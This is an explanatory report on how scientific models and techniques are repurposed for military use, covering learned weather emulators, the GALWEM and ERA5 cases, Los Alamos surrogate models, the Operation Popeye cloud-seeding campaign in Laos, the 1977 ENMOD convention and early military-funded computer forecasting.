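# How scientific AI systems are repurposed for military use, and what governs it

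## What it means to repurpose a scientific model for military use

On 1 October 2015 the United States Air Force replaced its main weather model with GALWEM (the Global Air-Land Weather Exploitation Model). GALWEM is an Air Force version of the Unified Model, the forecasting software of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. *U.S. Air Force Weather Modeling and the DTC* (Zapotocny, 2016) attributes the change to "the warfighter's global requirements", and *U.S. Air Force Global Weather Modeling* (McMillen) later listed GALWEM as the primary numerical input for all Air Force and Army operations.

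Repurposing means putting a model, dataset, computer or research team to military use when it was built, or its funding was justified, for a civilian purpose. Dual use means being suitable for both civilian and military purposes. *Dual use export controls*, an official EUR-Lex summary, states that European Union law defines dual-use items this way and expressly includes software and technology. Nearly any good weather model is dual-use, whether or not an air force ever runs it, but it is repurposed only at the point when someone decides to put it to military use.

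Dual use has another meaning in AI policy, which causes some confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines dual-use science by the contrast between beneficial applications and harmful misuse. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, reserves "dual-use foundation model" for large general models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make chemical weapons. This meaning covers a poisoner who uses a chatbot, but not an air force that uses a rain forecast. The civil and military meaning is the relevant one for repurposing.

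Scientific AI means machine-learning systems that predict, simulate or design things scientists study, such as weather, proteins or molecules, as well as general models that scientists use for this work. The 2015 version of GALWEM forecast the weather by solving equations, so it does not count as scientific AI. Militaries borrowed from science long before AI existed. AI mostly changes the resources this borrowing takes, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how each type of model works.

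### Simulations and trained networks

A physical simulation of the atmosphere stores temperature, pressure, wind and moisture as numbers at each point and height on a grid. The laws of physics determine how fast each number changes, so the program can calculate the state a few minutes later, then repeat the calculation from each new state until it reaches the forecast time. If $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, then $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$, where $F$ is physics that people have written as code. Forecasters call this numerical weather prediction. As McMillen described it, GALWEM ran these forecasts four times a day, ten days ahead, on a grid with points about 17 kilometres apart.

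A trained network computes $\hat{x}_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_t)$, where $f$ is a long chain of simple arithmetic and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each step affects the next. A training program sets the weights by giving the network an example state, comparing its prediction with what really came next, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. A learned weather model is a network trained this way on past weather. It solves no physics equations when it runs, which can greatly reduce the computing it needs. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civilian weather and ocean agency, began running such a model in December 2025, and ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) puts its computing needs at up to 99.7% below those of its physics-based counterpart.

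The examples have to come from somewhere, though, and often they come from a simulation. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), a thesis on networks that imitate physics programs, describes training on the output of conventional solvers as the prevalent practice. Researchers call the resulting network a surrogate or an emulator. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a surrogate inherits the limits of the simulation behind it and adds an error of its own, so its users should go back to the full simulator when a case falls outside the training examples. (The thesis did find, surprisingly, that an emulator can sometimes be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data.)

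People want surrogates anyway because full simulations can be too slow to run as often as needed. *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem* (Oyen, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, on a simulation in which an explosive drives layered materials into motion. One run takes about 45 minutes on two computers with 224 processor cores in total. The team expects that design work or a proper study of uncertainty would need thousands to millions of runs. A million consecutive runs on those computers would take about 85 years.

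Anyone who has a network's weights can keep training them on new data. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs a small fraction of the original training. For example, NOAA fine-tuned GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, on its own recent analyses of the atmosphere. Open weights are those a developer has published for anyone to download.

Most learned weather models depend on reanalysis, which fills the gaps in raw weather records. These gaps exist because observations come from scattered balloons and ships, and from satellites that may pass overhead only twice a day. A reanalysis starts with a short forecast from a physical model and compares it with every observation in a window of some hours. It then adjusts the model's starting state until the model's path fits both the forecast and the observations as well as their expected errors allow. The process repeats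 for each window through decades of weather, using one fixed version of the model. *Satellite Observations in Support of the Copernicus Climate Change Service* (Bell, Hersbach and colleagues, 2020) describes the product as a coherent record of how the atmosphere evolved.

The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It uses 12-hour windows and gives the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour at a spacing of 31 kilometres. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020) report in *The ERA5 global reanalysis* that it drew on 94.6 billion observations for the years 1979 to 2019 alone. This is close to ideal for training a network because it provides hundreds of thousands of states, each followed by the correct next state.

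### What moves, and what it costs to move it

A military that takes over scientific work may take the model, the data, the computer, or the people along with their funding, and the ways of obtaining each are very different.

A physical model is slow to transfer. The Air Force and the Met Office began their partnership in 2010, according to Stoffler's *The USAF GALWEM* (2017), and the model went into operation about five years later. Even then, the Air Force relied on the Met Office for GALWEM's starting conditions. A trained network, by contrast, is a file of weights and a modest amount of code, and copying it takes minutes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can fine-tune away the developer's safeguards.

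For data, the important difference is between an archive and a live feed. A user of the ERA5 archive needs to do little more than download it. *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* (Hersbach, 2023) describes a record that starts in 1940 and is extended daily, and the guide containing that description lists the record's usage restrictions as "None". A live feed lasts only as long as its owner keeps it running, and the owner may well be the military. In June 2025 the US Navy announced that it would stop sharing satellite data that civilian hurricane forecasters rely on. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Defense Department reversed the decision after other government agencies responded, and agreed to keep sharing the data until the sensor failed or the programme ended in September 2026.

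A computer is the one item on the list that nobody can copy. Its owner can reassign it without moving it, either by giving its hours to other users or by connecting it to a classified network, which is cut off from public networks and open only to people with security clearance. Los Alamos connected its Venado supercomputer to such a network. Civilian science then loses every hour used for weapons work, whereas a downloaded file remains available to civilian scientists. A computer is also a large object that a customs officer can stop at a border.

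Scientists have knowledge that isn't recorded in any file. When the Air Force wanted GALWEM to run faster, it went to a group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that works on computing for climate and earth science. The group's leader, Kate Evans, said in the lab's announcement that she and her colleagues would draw on their experience with several Earth system models. This required only a budget and the scientists' agreement, not the transfer of secrets. Scientists can refuse such work, but they also need salaries, and a change of funder can turn a civilian group into a military one with the same staff.

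### What stands in the way

A barrier is anything that stops repurposing, slows it or makes it more expensive. Some barriers are institutional and depend on who runs and pays for the work. For example, a university committed to civilian research can turn down a defence contract. Other barriers are legal and come from a treaty, statute or licence. An exporter in the EU, for instance, needs official permission to send listed dual-use items abroad. According to EUR-Lex's summary, even a researcher who sends them electronically counts as an exporter.

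Technical barriers are whatever a new user must rebuild or relearn, and people tend to underrate them for software. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) notes that experts disagree about how easily civilian AI adapts to defence. The Los Alamos study tested something close to an easy case of adaptation. Oyen and colleagues took networks that other researchers had trained on openly available physics data, mostly fluid flow and waves, and fine-tuned them on the explosive-driven simulation. The standard open datasets have up to five physical quantities on a grid of 128 by 128 points, over about 20 time steps. The laboratory's simulation has eight quantities, a grid of 1,120 by 400 and 100 time steps, which makes each run more than 200 times larger.

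The pretrained networks performed badly overall. One of them, POSEIDON, repeated the same picture after the first few time steps. In some others' predictions, thin layers of material vanished. SPUS gave reasonable results, but only after the team fitted new input and output stages and changed what the network was learning to predict. The most accurate network was one the team trained from scratch on its own simulations.

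The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pretrained networks, which had 38 example runs to learn from where the winner had 3,850. Los Alamos could produce that many runs in roughly four months of computing on a single pair of machines, so the barrier delayed the laboratory but did not stop it. A group without such a simulator would have been stuck. NOAA's experience with GraphCast looks like the opposite case, probably because NOAA used the network for the job it already did. The atmosphere obeys the same physics over an airbase as over a farm. When the military and civilian tasks are the same, there may be hardly any technical barrier.

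### What the military does with it

"Military use" covers activities that differ a good deal in how directly they hurt anyone. The least direct is providing information. Crews use forecasts to learn whether cloud will cover the runway, and commanders use them to learn which night will be clear. This information can still contribute to harm. The page *557th Weather Wing Units* describes the mission of the Air Force's weather wing as providing insights that "expose adversary vulnerabilities".

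Science can also support weapons design. Engineers simulate thousands of variants of a device before anybody builds one, and a fast surrogate model lets them try many more. Oyen and colleagues discuss engineering design in general terms, and a manufacturer could use the same sort of surrogate to study its production tolerances. Finally, the scientific technique may itself be the weapon, as when American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Operation Popeye to prolong the rains.

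These labels describe what a user does, so all of them can apply to the same dataset. Wind measurements are usually harmless, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, weapons experts told Reuters that live wind data could help in planning a chemical or biological attack. Levinson's *West curbs Russia's access to weather data* quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who explains that an attacker who releases a cloud of gas does not want it "blowing back on your own forces".

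The law can depend on the same distinction. Under EU rules, an item on no control list still needs an export permit if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the buyer intends some other military use, the general rule requires a permit only if the destination is under an arms embargo, although member states can add their own requirements. A weather model may therefore be exported without a permit to an air force in a country that is not under an embargo, but it needs one if the buyer intends to use it to plan a gas attack.

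### Four questions, and a doubt about origins

Cases of repurposing can be compared by asking what moved, who had authority over it, what stood in the way, and what happened in the end. In the case of Russian weather data, EUMETSAT, the European organisation that operates weather satellites, supplied a live feed to 21 users in Russia. Its member states had authority over the feed. On a Monday in March 2022, EUMETSAT's spokesman was still defending the free exchange of weather data, but on the Tuesday a special council of those states suspended the Russian licences. This legal barrier worked at once, at least on paper. Within weeks, the head of Russia's weather service said that forecasts would hardly suffer because other satellites, mainly Russian ones, had filled the gap, as Interfax's *Quality of weather forecasts in Russia hasn't changed* (2022) reported. He had every reason to say so,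 but the claim is plausible given how much weather data a large country collects for itself.

Repurposing assumes that a model or dataset was civilian to begin with, which is often doubtful. A European forecasting centre made the ERA5 reanalysis with EU climate money, but Hersbach and colleagues list among its inputs two decades of microwave measurements from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program, a set of American military satellites. Fennig, Schröder and colleagues, who cleaned up and published such measurements, name reanalysis as one of their regular uses. A network trained on ERA5 has therefore learned in part from military instruments, before any armed force has shown an interest in it.

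Some projects have both civilian and military purposes from the start. STEADFAST, a Dutch research project on teams of human operators and drone swarms, has military and first-responder operations in its full title, and was not converted from an earlier civilian version. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study from within the project, Longo (2026) observes that data, algorithms and categories move between the two uses, and argues that limits on purpose must be built into the design from the start.

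The Air Force helped create the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), its main forecast model from 2006 until GALWEM arrived. The U.S. Air Force's *Weather agency employs new forecast model* names the model's creators as the National Center for Atmospheric Research, NOAA, universities from several countries, and the Air Force. WRF could easily be mistaken for an academic product that the military adopted, because university scientists use it all over the world.

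## Cloud seeding, from an industrial laboratory to the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Cloud seeding also has both civilian and military origins. In July 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, put dry ice into a freezer full of cold fog, which turned into ice crystals. Schaefer worked for a private company and was not trying to build a weapon, but he and his superior, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Irving Langmuir, had studied cold clouds during World War II because the military wanted to know how ice forms on aircraft. By early 1947 the armed forces were funding the seeding research, and twenty years later American crews were using cloud seeding to try to wash out roads in Laos.

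### How seeding is supposed to make rain

Water droplets in a cloud often stay liquid well below 0 °C, or "supercooled", because a droplet usually needs a particle of the right kind to freeze around. Dry ice, at about −78 °C, is cold enough to make ice crystals form without any particle. Later in 1946 Bernard Vonnegut, also at General Electric, found that silver iodide smoke makes ice crystals form at milder temperatures. Its crystals are so similar to ice that water freezes onto them, and an aircraft can release the smoke from a small flare.

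Once a cloud contains a few ice crystals, they grow by drawing water from the droplets. At −15 °C, air with just enough vapour to keep a droplet from evaporating has about 16% more than is needed to keep ice from doing the same. The surplus freezes onto the crystals, the droplets evaporate and replace it, and the crystals eventually become heavy enough to fall. If the air below is warm, they melt and land as rain.

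Freezing also releases heat. If one gram of supercooled water freezes in each kilogram of air, the air warms by about a third of a degree. Even this small warming makes the air rise faster and pull in moist air from below, so the cloud can grow much taller. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, who described the wartime programme to senators in 1974, relied mainly on this second effect. He said that the part of a cloud above the freezing level usually doubled in volume within three to five minutes of seeding (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Weather Modification*, hearing record, 1974).

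Neither effect can produce rain from a clear sky. Seeding needs a cloud that already holds supercooled water and is close to raining, so it is very hard to tell whether the seeding did anything.

### Project Cirrus and Project Stormfury

From 1947 to 1952, General Electric worked on cloud seeding under an Army contract called Project Cirrus, with aircraft and crews from the Navy and Air Force. In October 1947, a crew dropped dry ice into a hurricane off the south-eastern United States. The storm turned and struck Georgia. Langmuir took credit for the turn, but later analysis indicated that it had begun before the seeding. Much of the field's other work was also inconclusive. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* describes costly research programmes that always seemed about to prove something but never produced convincing results.

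*Make It Rain* (Harper, 2017), a history of American weather control, attributes the field's funding to the standing of the people who asked for it. Langmuir and the physicist Edward Teller were famous, and they thought weather control mostly required laboratory time and money. Meteorologists, who in the early 1950s struggled to forecast 36 hours ahead, disagreed, but officials tended to discount their views.

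Project Stormfury, which the civilian Weather Bureau and the Navy began in 1962, tried to weaken hurricanes. Crews would seed the clouds just outside the ring of thunderstorms around the eye to freeze supercooled water in them, so that the released heat would build a new, wider ring. Air spiralling inward speeds up as it nears the centre, so a wider ring should mean slower peak winds. Crews seeded Hurricane Debbie in August 1969, and on one of the days its peak winds fell by about 30%. Researchers later found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method to work, and that they often form wider rings without seeding.

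By 1974 the civilian Department of Commerce led Stormfury and the Pentagon lent it aircraft. The important participant for the war in Southeast Asia was the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California, a weapons laboratory that designed silver iodide flares. Harper reports that its team learned from Stormfury how tropical clouds respond to seeding, and from a project in the Sierra Nevada how clouds over mountains respond. Laos has tropical clouds over mountains, so the team had little to relearn. It also didn't have to obtain anything from a reluctant civilian owner.

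### A test in Laos and a drought in India

In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed seeding the clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of mostly unpaved roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. The summer monsoon made these roads impassable every year. Seeding was supposed to make them muddy earlier and keep them muddy longer.

The China Lake team seeded clouds 56 times over the Laotian panhandle in October 1966, and the Pentagon judged that more than 85% of the clouds had reacted favourably. On 9 November the US commander in the Pacific declared the method a valuable tactical weapon. Harper notes that the team had photographs, radar images and flight logs showing clouds that swelled after seeding, but no quantitative results. This was thin evidence for the commander's claim, because a cloud can swell without dropping much rain on a road.

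In December 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara offered to seed clouds over India, which was in the second year of a severe drought, with famine threatening the state of Bihar. The Laotian rainy season would not return until spring, and the Pentagon wanted somewhere else to try its flares. President Lyndon Johnson was holding back American grain to force agricultural reforms, while the State Department was looking for a technical project that might raise India's prestige and discourage it from building a nuclear bomb.

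The resulting project, GROMET, was a relief mission run covertly. Down To Earth's *Governing the clouds* reports that an unmarked military transport landed in Delhi on 23 January 1967 with 17 atmospheric scientists from China Lake. According to Harper, the Americans entered India as tourists and flew small civilian Cessnas, and officials prepared to tell any journalists who asked that the work was agricultural research. For weeks Bihar had no clouds to seed. When the team found some in February, rain fell from them, but much of it evaporated in the dry air, and nobody could measure how much reached the ground.

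Chester Bowles, the US ambassador, wanted to hand the project to a civilian agency and continue into the summer, when there would be plenty of clouds. Harper found no sign that this happened. She argues that military secrecy helped end the civilian use of the technique, because seeded clouds had a distinctive shape and Washington did not want anyone to connect the odd clouds over India with those over Laos. The 1967 monsoon was good anyway, and India harvested a bumper crop.

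### Operation Popeye

Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, told the president in early 1967 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a full seeding campaign along the Laotian panhandle and into southern North Vietnam. The State Department supported this only conditionally. It worried about crops and civilians near the coast, wanted better evidence that seeding would slow supplies, and recommended an experimental run limited to choke points on the roads. Hornig himself warned that the public would eventually find out. Johnson approved the operation, and flights began on 20 March 1967. The programme had several code names, the best known being Popeye.

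Crews flew from Thailand in three WC-130 weather aircraft and two RF-4C reconnaissance jets. A pilot looked for an updraft inside a cloud and released flares about half a mile apart. Each flare burned for roughly 36 seconds while falling 3,000 feet. The effect on a cloud normally lasted about half an hour. In ideal conditions, continuous seeding could join groups of clouds into one storm perhaps 20 miles across, which might last six hours.

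The Pentagon gave the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations these totals:

| Year | Sorties | Seeding units |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 591 | 6,570 |
| 1968 | 734 | 7,420 |
| 1969 | 528 | 9,457 |
| 1970 | 277 | 8,312 |
| 1971 | 333 | 11,288 |
| 1972 | 139 | 4,362 |
| Total | 2,602 | 47,409 |

The first area authorised for seeding was in Laos and a small part of North Vietnam. It expanded to include more of both countries on 11 July 1967 and the A Shau Valley in South Vietnam that September. Seeding over North Vietnam ended on 1 November 1968, the day Johnson announced a halt to the bombing there, and never resumed, although the bombing did. In 1972 the area expanded to include north-eastern Cambodia. The last flight was on 5 July that year.

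These expansions went well beyond choke points. In May 1967 Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a proposal to flood the basin of the Song Ca, a river in North Vietnam. Harper quotes his estimates of one to three feet of flooding near the coast and the loss of about 10% of North Vietnam's rice production. In the same memo, Rostow found "no significant danger to life, health or sanitation", reasoning that local people lived in houses on stilts. Hornig disagreed and expected food shortages for small children, the old and the sick.

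The area added that July included the Song Ca basin, although Harper could not find a record of Johnson's decision. Weekly reports up to 13 July show no seeding in the basin. Seven years later, Soyster gave senators the same assurance about life, health and sanitation in almost the same words, but without the rice estimate.

### How much rain it made

Soyster told the senators that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas. The figure came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had too few rain gauges to measure the increase. The agency used the number of flares and the physical properties of the air to calculate how much rain seeding should have added, and compared this with the rain it would have predicted without seeding. This calculation assumes that seeding works, so more flares would presumably produce a higher estimate whether or not any extra rain fell.

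The Pentagon's detailed example, from June 1971, has the same weakness. Crews judged 1,275 of that month's 1,391 flares successful, but they were judging their own work by watching clouds they had chosen for looking ready to grow. Analysts listed 329 stretches of road as "influenced", which meant only that water from a seeded cloud could have reached them. Reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage on 46 of these, and even there nobody could separate the effect of seeded rain from that of the ordinary monsoon.

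The drop in traffic in 1971 is hard to attribute to cloud seeding because the monsoon arrives in the same months. Sensors in eastern Laos detected over 9,000 enemy supply movements a week at the beginning of April and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but Soyster himself had explained that the monsoon normally makes the roads nearly impassable by late June. Two of the largest weekly drops came in June, one in the week of the heaviest seeding and the other in a week when a typhoon brought rain to the trail.

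A fair test would have involved seeding a random half of the suitable clouds and measuring the rain under both halves. According to Harper, crews no longer had to randomise once the programme became operational. That is understandable, since a commander who believes in a weapon won't want to withhold it from half the targets. But it meant that the Pentagon learned very little from six seasons of flying about whether seeding worked.

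Dennis Doolin, the deputy assistant secretary of defense who led the Pentagon's delegation, said that seeding had possibly added two inches of rain where 21 would have fallen anyway, and doubted that anyone on the ground would notice. That is an increase of about 10%, and Soyster acknowledged that rainfall naturally varied by more than that from year to year. This does not prove that the flares had no effect. The programme cost about $3.6 million a year and used aircraft that were already in Thailand for other work, so commanders could justify it even if they thought the benefit was small.

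### Who knew, and who did not

At the time, no specific rule prohibited rainmaking in Vietnam. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified in January 1974, had looked for a principle of international law that it would violate and had not found one. The remaining check was that other officials or Congress might object, but they could do so only if they knew about it.

About 1,400 people held clearance for the programme, most of whom were carrying it out. The Pentagon informed the chairmen of four congressional committees, but not the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency or, as far as Doolin knew, the government of Thailand, where the aircraft were based. Doolin, who had been responsible for East Asia policy for years, learned about the seeding from a newspaper. Crews filed genuine weather reports through the ordinary worldwide channels, which gave the flights cover as weather reconnaissance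 missions.

An interagency committee under Herman Pollack of the State Department studied weather modification policy in 1972 and reached no conclusions about its military side. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations later asked whether Pollack's committee had sought information about Southeast Asia, where the military had been making rain. The Pentagon replied in writing that the committee had asked, but that the Pentagon had refused its request because the information was too highly classified.

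Cabinet (2001) credits Jack Anderson's newspaper column with breaking the story of the cloud seeding in 1971, and Seymour Hersh followed with a front-page article in the *New York Times* in July 1972. The leaked Pentagon Papers also mentioned rainmaking over Laos, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*.

Meanwhile, Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island had been writing to the Pentagon. He received little in reply, published the letters, and in 1972 proposed a resolution against weather warfare with 13 other senators. On 18 April 1972, Senator J. William Fulbright asked Defense Secretary Melvin Laird directly about weather warfare. The Texas Observer (1972) printed Laird's reply: "We have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam." This was false, as the Pentagon's own figures show 1,115 seeding units over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968. It was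 also evasive, because the programme was still running in Laos.

Laird corrected himself in a letter to Fulbright in January 1974, saying he had never approved such flights and had only just heard of them. This could be true, since the flights ended before he took office. The Pentagon then insisted on keeping the letter secret.

Pell held a hearing in July 1972, and a year later the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a resolution calling for a treaty. His draft would have banned any use of weather modification as a weapon, expressly including attempts to increase rainfall, and military research towards such use. After another public hearing in January 1974, he finally got the top-secret briefing on 20 March, and the committee published it in May. Pell was puzzled that anyone had guarded something so modest so closely. He said he worried less about rainmaking than about what might follow it, such as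 steered hurricanes or artificial earthquakes.

Even this briefing was incomplete. The Pentagon never supplied the list of White House officials who had approved the operation. Its witnesses said that, as far as they knew, this was the government's only classified weather operation in ten years, though Doolin also said they could speak only for their own department. But the CIA's *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia* (1967), a one-page note released in 2017, acknowledged the agency's own rainmaking experiments there to impede the enemy.

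### What the 1977 convention bans

President Richard Nixon agreed with the Soviet Union in July 1974 to discuss limits on environmental warfare, but his administration was divided over which limits to seek. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* (1974) describes the disagreement. The Joint Chiefs preferred no restrictions. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban all hostile uses, including rainmaking. The office of the Secretary of Defense proposed to ban only techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", which would still have allowed local changes to rain and fog.

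The argument for the narrower ban was that a few aircraft seeding clouds in a war zone might be impossible to detect, and governments are reluctant to make commitments they cannot verify. The argument against it was that it would embarrass the United States. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1974), Henry Kissinger warned President Gerald Ford that critics would accuse Washington of proposing to "prohibit everything except the things we know how to do and have done". He still recommended the narrower ban, at least as an opening position, and Ford approved.

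The final treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), kept a threshold. It opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978. Under Article I of the United Nations text, each party promises not to destroy, damage or injure another party through the hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", or to help anyone else do so. Article II defines these techniques as those that change the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

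The negotiators recorded what the threshold words mean in a set of Understandings, which are part of the negotiating record and not of the treaty itself. The United Nations treaty series reproduces them:

- "Widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or approximately a season.
- "Severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

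The treaty joins the three words with "or", so meeting one of them is enough. But the use must also be hostile and must damage another party to the treaty. The ban therefore doesn't cover a government that floods its own valleys or those of a country that never joined.

Under Article III, the convention may not hinder peaceful use, and parties undertake to share scientific information about it as fully as possible. Farmers can therefore keep seeding clouds, and states can keep developing the flares. The final convention omits Pell's proposed ban on military research.

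Article V deals with suspected violations. Parties first consult each other, and any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which must meet within a month and report on the facts. A party that believes another has broken the treaty can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate, and the other parties must cooperate. However, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto action by the Council. In *A Sleeping Giant?* (2024), a legal study of the convention, Jarose concedes that the veto limits formal enforcement against a major power, but thinks a clear legal duty would still help other states apply pressure.

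### Did the treaty stop weather warfare?

No state is known to have fought another campaign like Popeye, but the dates suggest that ENMOD is not the reason. The last seeding flight took place more than four years before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty's text. The United States cut its spending on weather modification sharply between 1972 and 1975, and Harper reports that the armed forces had removed unclassified research on it from their budgets by fiscal year 1978, which ended days before the treaty took effect.

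The more cynical reading is that governments gave up something they had already found to be of little use. The internal papers mostly support this. In 1974 the Department of Defense called the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain, and its only two operational programmes cleared fog. Guhin described weather modification as a "weapon of opportunity" that works only when a suitable cloud, a target and a ready aircraft happen to coincide. Kissinger had told Nixon that the Joint Chiefs did not think the narrower ban would seriously damage the US military position. He did not find the military case for keeping even rainmaking very strong.

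The Pentagon may have fought to keep rainmaking out of the ban, despite its doubtful value, because even a small benefit can be worth defending when it costs almost nothing. Officials may also have overestimated how much their threshold exempted. A storm 20 miles across covers about 800 square kilometres, which fits the later definition of "widespread", and Popeye was meant to lengthen a whole rainy season. Guhin thought that the narrower option would forbid "continuous and extended precipitation modification". A repeat of Popeye against a party to the treaty could therefore be illegal if the victim could prove that the seeding caused damage. That would be difficult, given how badly the Pentagon failed to measure the rain it produced.

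The cynical reading is closer to the truth, but it leaves out the role of publicity. Secrecy let Popeye run for six seasons despite doubtful results, and exposure made a marginal weapon a political liability. ENMOD later made it harder to return to weather warfare, which could matter if someone learns to control the weather properly. Jarose counts 78 parties to the treaty and argues that its ban already covers cruder methods than most lawyers assume, such as burning or poisoning land on a large scale. States have accepted since 1992 that the ban can cover widespread use of herbicides.

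ENMOD does not restrict forecasting. A forecast changes nothing in the atmosphere, so it is not a "deliberate manipulation of natural processes", even if an air force uses it to choose a night for bombing. At most, a government that supplied forecasts for another state's banned operation might break its promise not to assist. The treaty therefore did not cover the computer models that the mathematician John von Neumann promoted, partly in the hope of controlling the weather, or Nile Blue, the Pentagon's own climate-modelling project. A wider rule would have been difficult because, as Taubenfeld told the senators in 1974, large civilian research programmes on the atmosphere were more likely than weapons laboratories to make weather control possible one day, and hardly any scientists wanted to stop them.

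## Computer models of weather and climate under military funding, 1946–1976

John von Neumann was simulating nuclear explosions when he became interested in the weather. Both are nonlinear problems of fluid motion, in which doubling a cause does not simply double its effect. Edwards reports in *A Brief History of Atmospheric GCMs* that von Neumann saw the parallel immediately. He began promoting computer forecasts in 1946, soon after the Army's ENIAC, an early electronic computer, came into operation.

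He was also thinking about war. At the end of 1945 he called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton, New Jersey, where they agreed that people might be able to modify the weather on purpose. The American Institute of Physics gives the example of causing a drought to ruin the Soviet harvest during a war. Planning such an attack required knowing how the atmosphere would respond. The only way to find out without trying it was to build a computer model, which could also be used to forecast rain for farmers.

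*The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recounts that in May 1946 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann worked, proposed a Meteorology Project, which the Navy agreed to fund. The project always had joint support from the civilian Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force, according to *From ad hoc committee to (almost) operational NWP* (Harper, 2004). Computer forecasting therefore had no purely civilian period before the military became involved.

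### The ENIAC forecasts of 1950

Von Neumann persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead the project, which ran from 1948 to 1956. Charney's group began with a very simple model. It treats the atmosphere as a single sheet of air and follows one quantity, the height at which the pressure falls to 500 millibars, about half its value at sea level. Up there the wind blows roughly along the contours of the height map, and it blows faster where the contours are closer together. The heights therefore determine the wind, and the wind determines the spin of the air at each point, which meteorologists call vorticity. The model's main assumption is that air keeps its total spin as it travels:

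$$\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial t} = -\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla\eta$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the wind, and $\eta$ is the air's spin relative to the ground plus the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. This total spin changes at a fixed place only because the wind brings in air with a different spin. The program calculated the change at every grid point, solved for the heights that matched the new spin, and started again from the resulting map. Each cycle moved the forecast ahead by one to three hours.

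In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (1950), Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann explain that they did not use the fuller equations of motion because they thought a forecast would need too many steps for their computer. The fuller equations also describe gravity waves, which travel at about 300 metres a second. A program must take short time steps to follow waves that fast, or its errors grow until they ruin the forecast. A one-day forecast would have taken nearly 100 steps of 15 minutes or less.

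That computer was the Army's ENIAC, at the Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland. The Weather Bureau asked the Army for time on it on the group's behalf because von Neumann's own machine was behind schedule. Five meteorologists arrived on 5 March 1950 and worked there for 33 days and nights. Their grid had 19 by 16 points, up to 736 kilometres apart. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so the team stored everything else on punched cards, using about 100,000. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, much of it spent sorting and feeding cards. Two years later von Neumann's machine produced the same forecast in five minutes.

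The team made four forecasts from weather maps of early 1949 and judged the results mixed. It called the forecast from 5 January "uniformly poor", because the predicted storm over the United States moved too slowly and had the wrong shape. The forecasts from 30 and 31 January were better, and correctly predicted how the winds would turn over the North Sea. The forecast from 13 February was hard to judge because the main changes happened over the Atlantic and the west coast of North America, and there were hardly any observations from the ocean.

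Nobody had scored the four forecasts objectively until Lynch re-created them from a reanalysis that reaches back to 1948. He compared each with a "persistence" forecast, which simply assumes that tomorrow's map will look like today's. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table:

| Starting date (1949) | Height error, ENIAC model (m) | Height error, persistence (m) | Slope score, ENIAC model | Slope score, persistence |
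|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Persistence had a smaller height error than the computer in three of the four forecasts. The computer did better in all four on the slope score, which meteorologists call S1, though only barely for 5 January. S1 measures how well a forecast predicts the steepness of the height map. Slopes matter more to most users because they determine the wind. Part of the height error was a shift of the whole map up or down, which does not affect the slopes. So the forecasts had some skill, more than most meteorologists had expected from such a crude model.

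### One forecasting unit for three services

On 1 July 1954 the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy opened the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit in the Washington area. NOAA describes it as a way for civilian and military services to pool resources for the best new computers. According to NOAA's *Our History*, the unit first issued forecasts made by hand, and it installed its own computer, an IBM 701, in March 1955.

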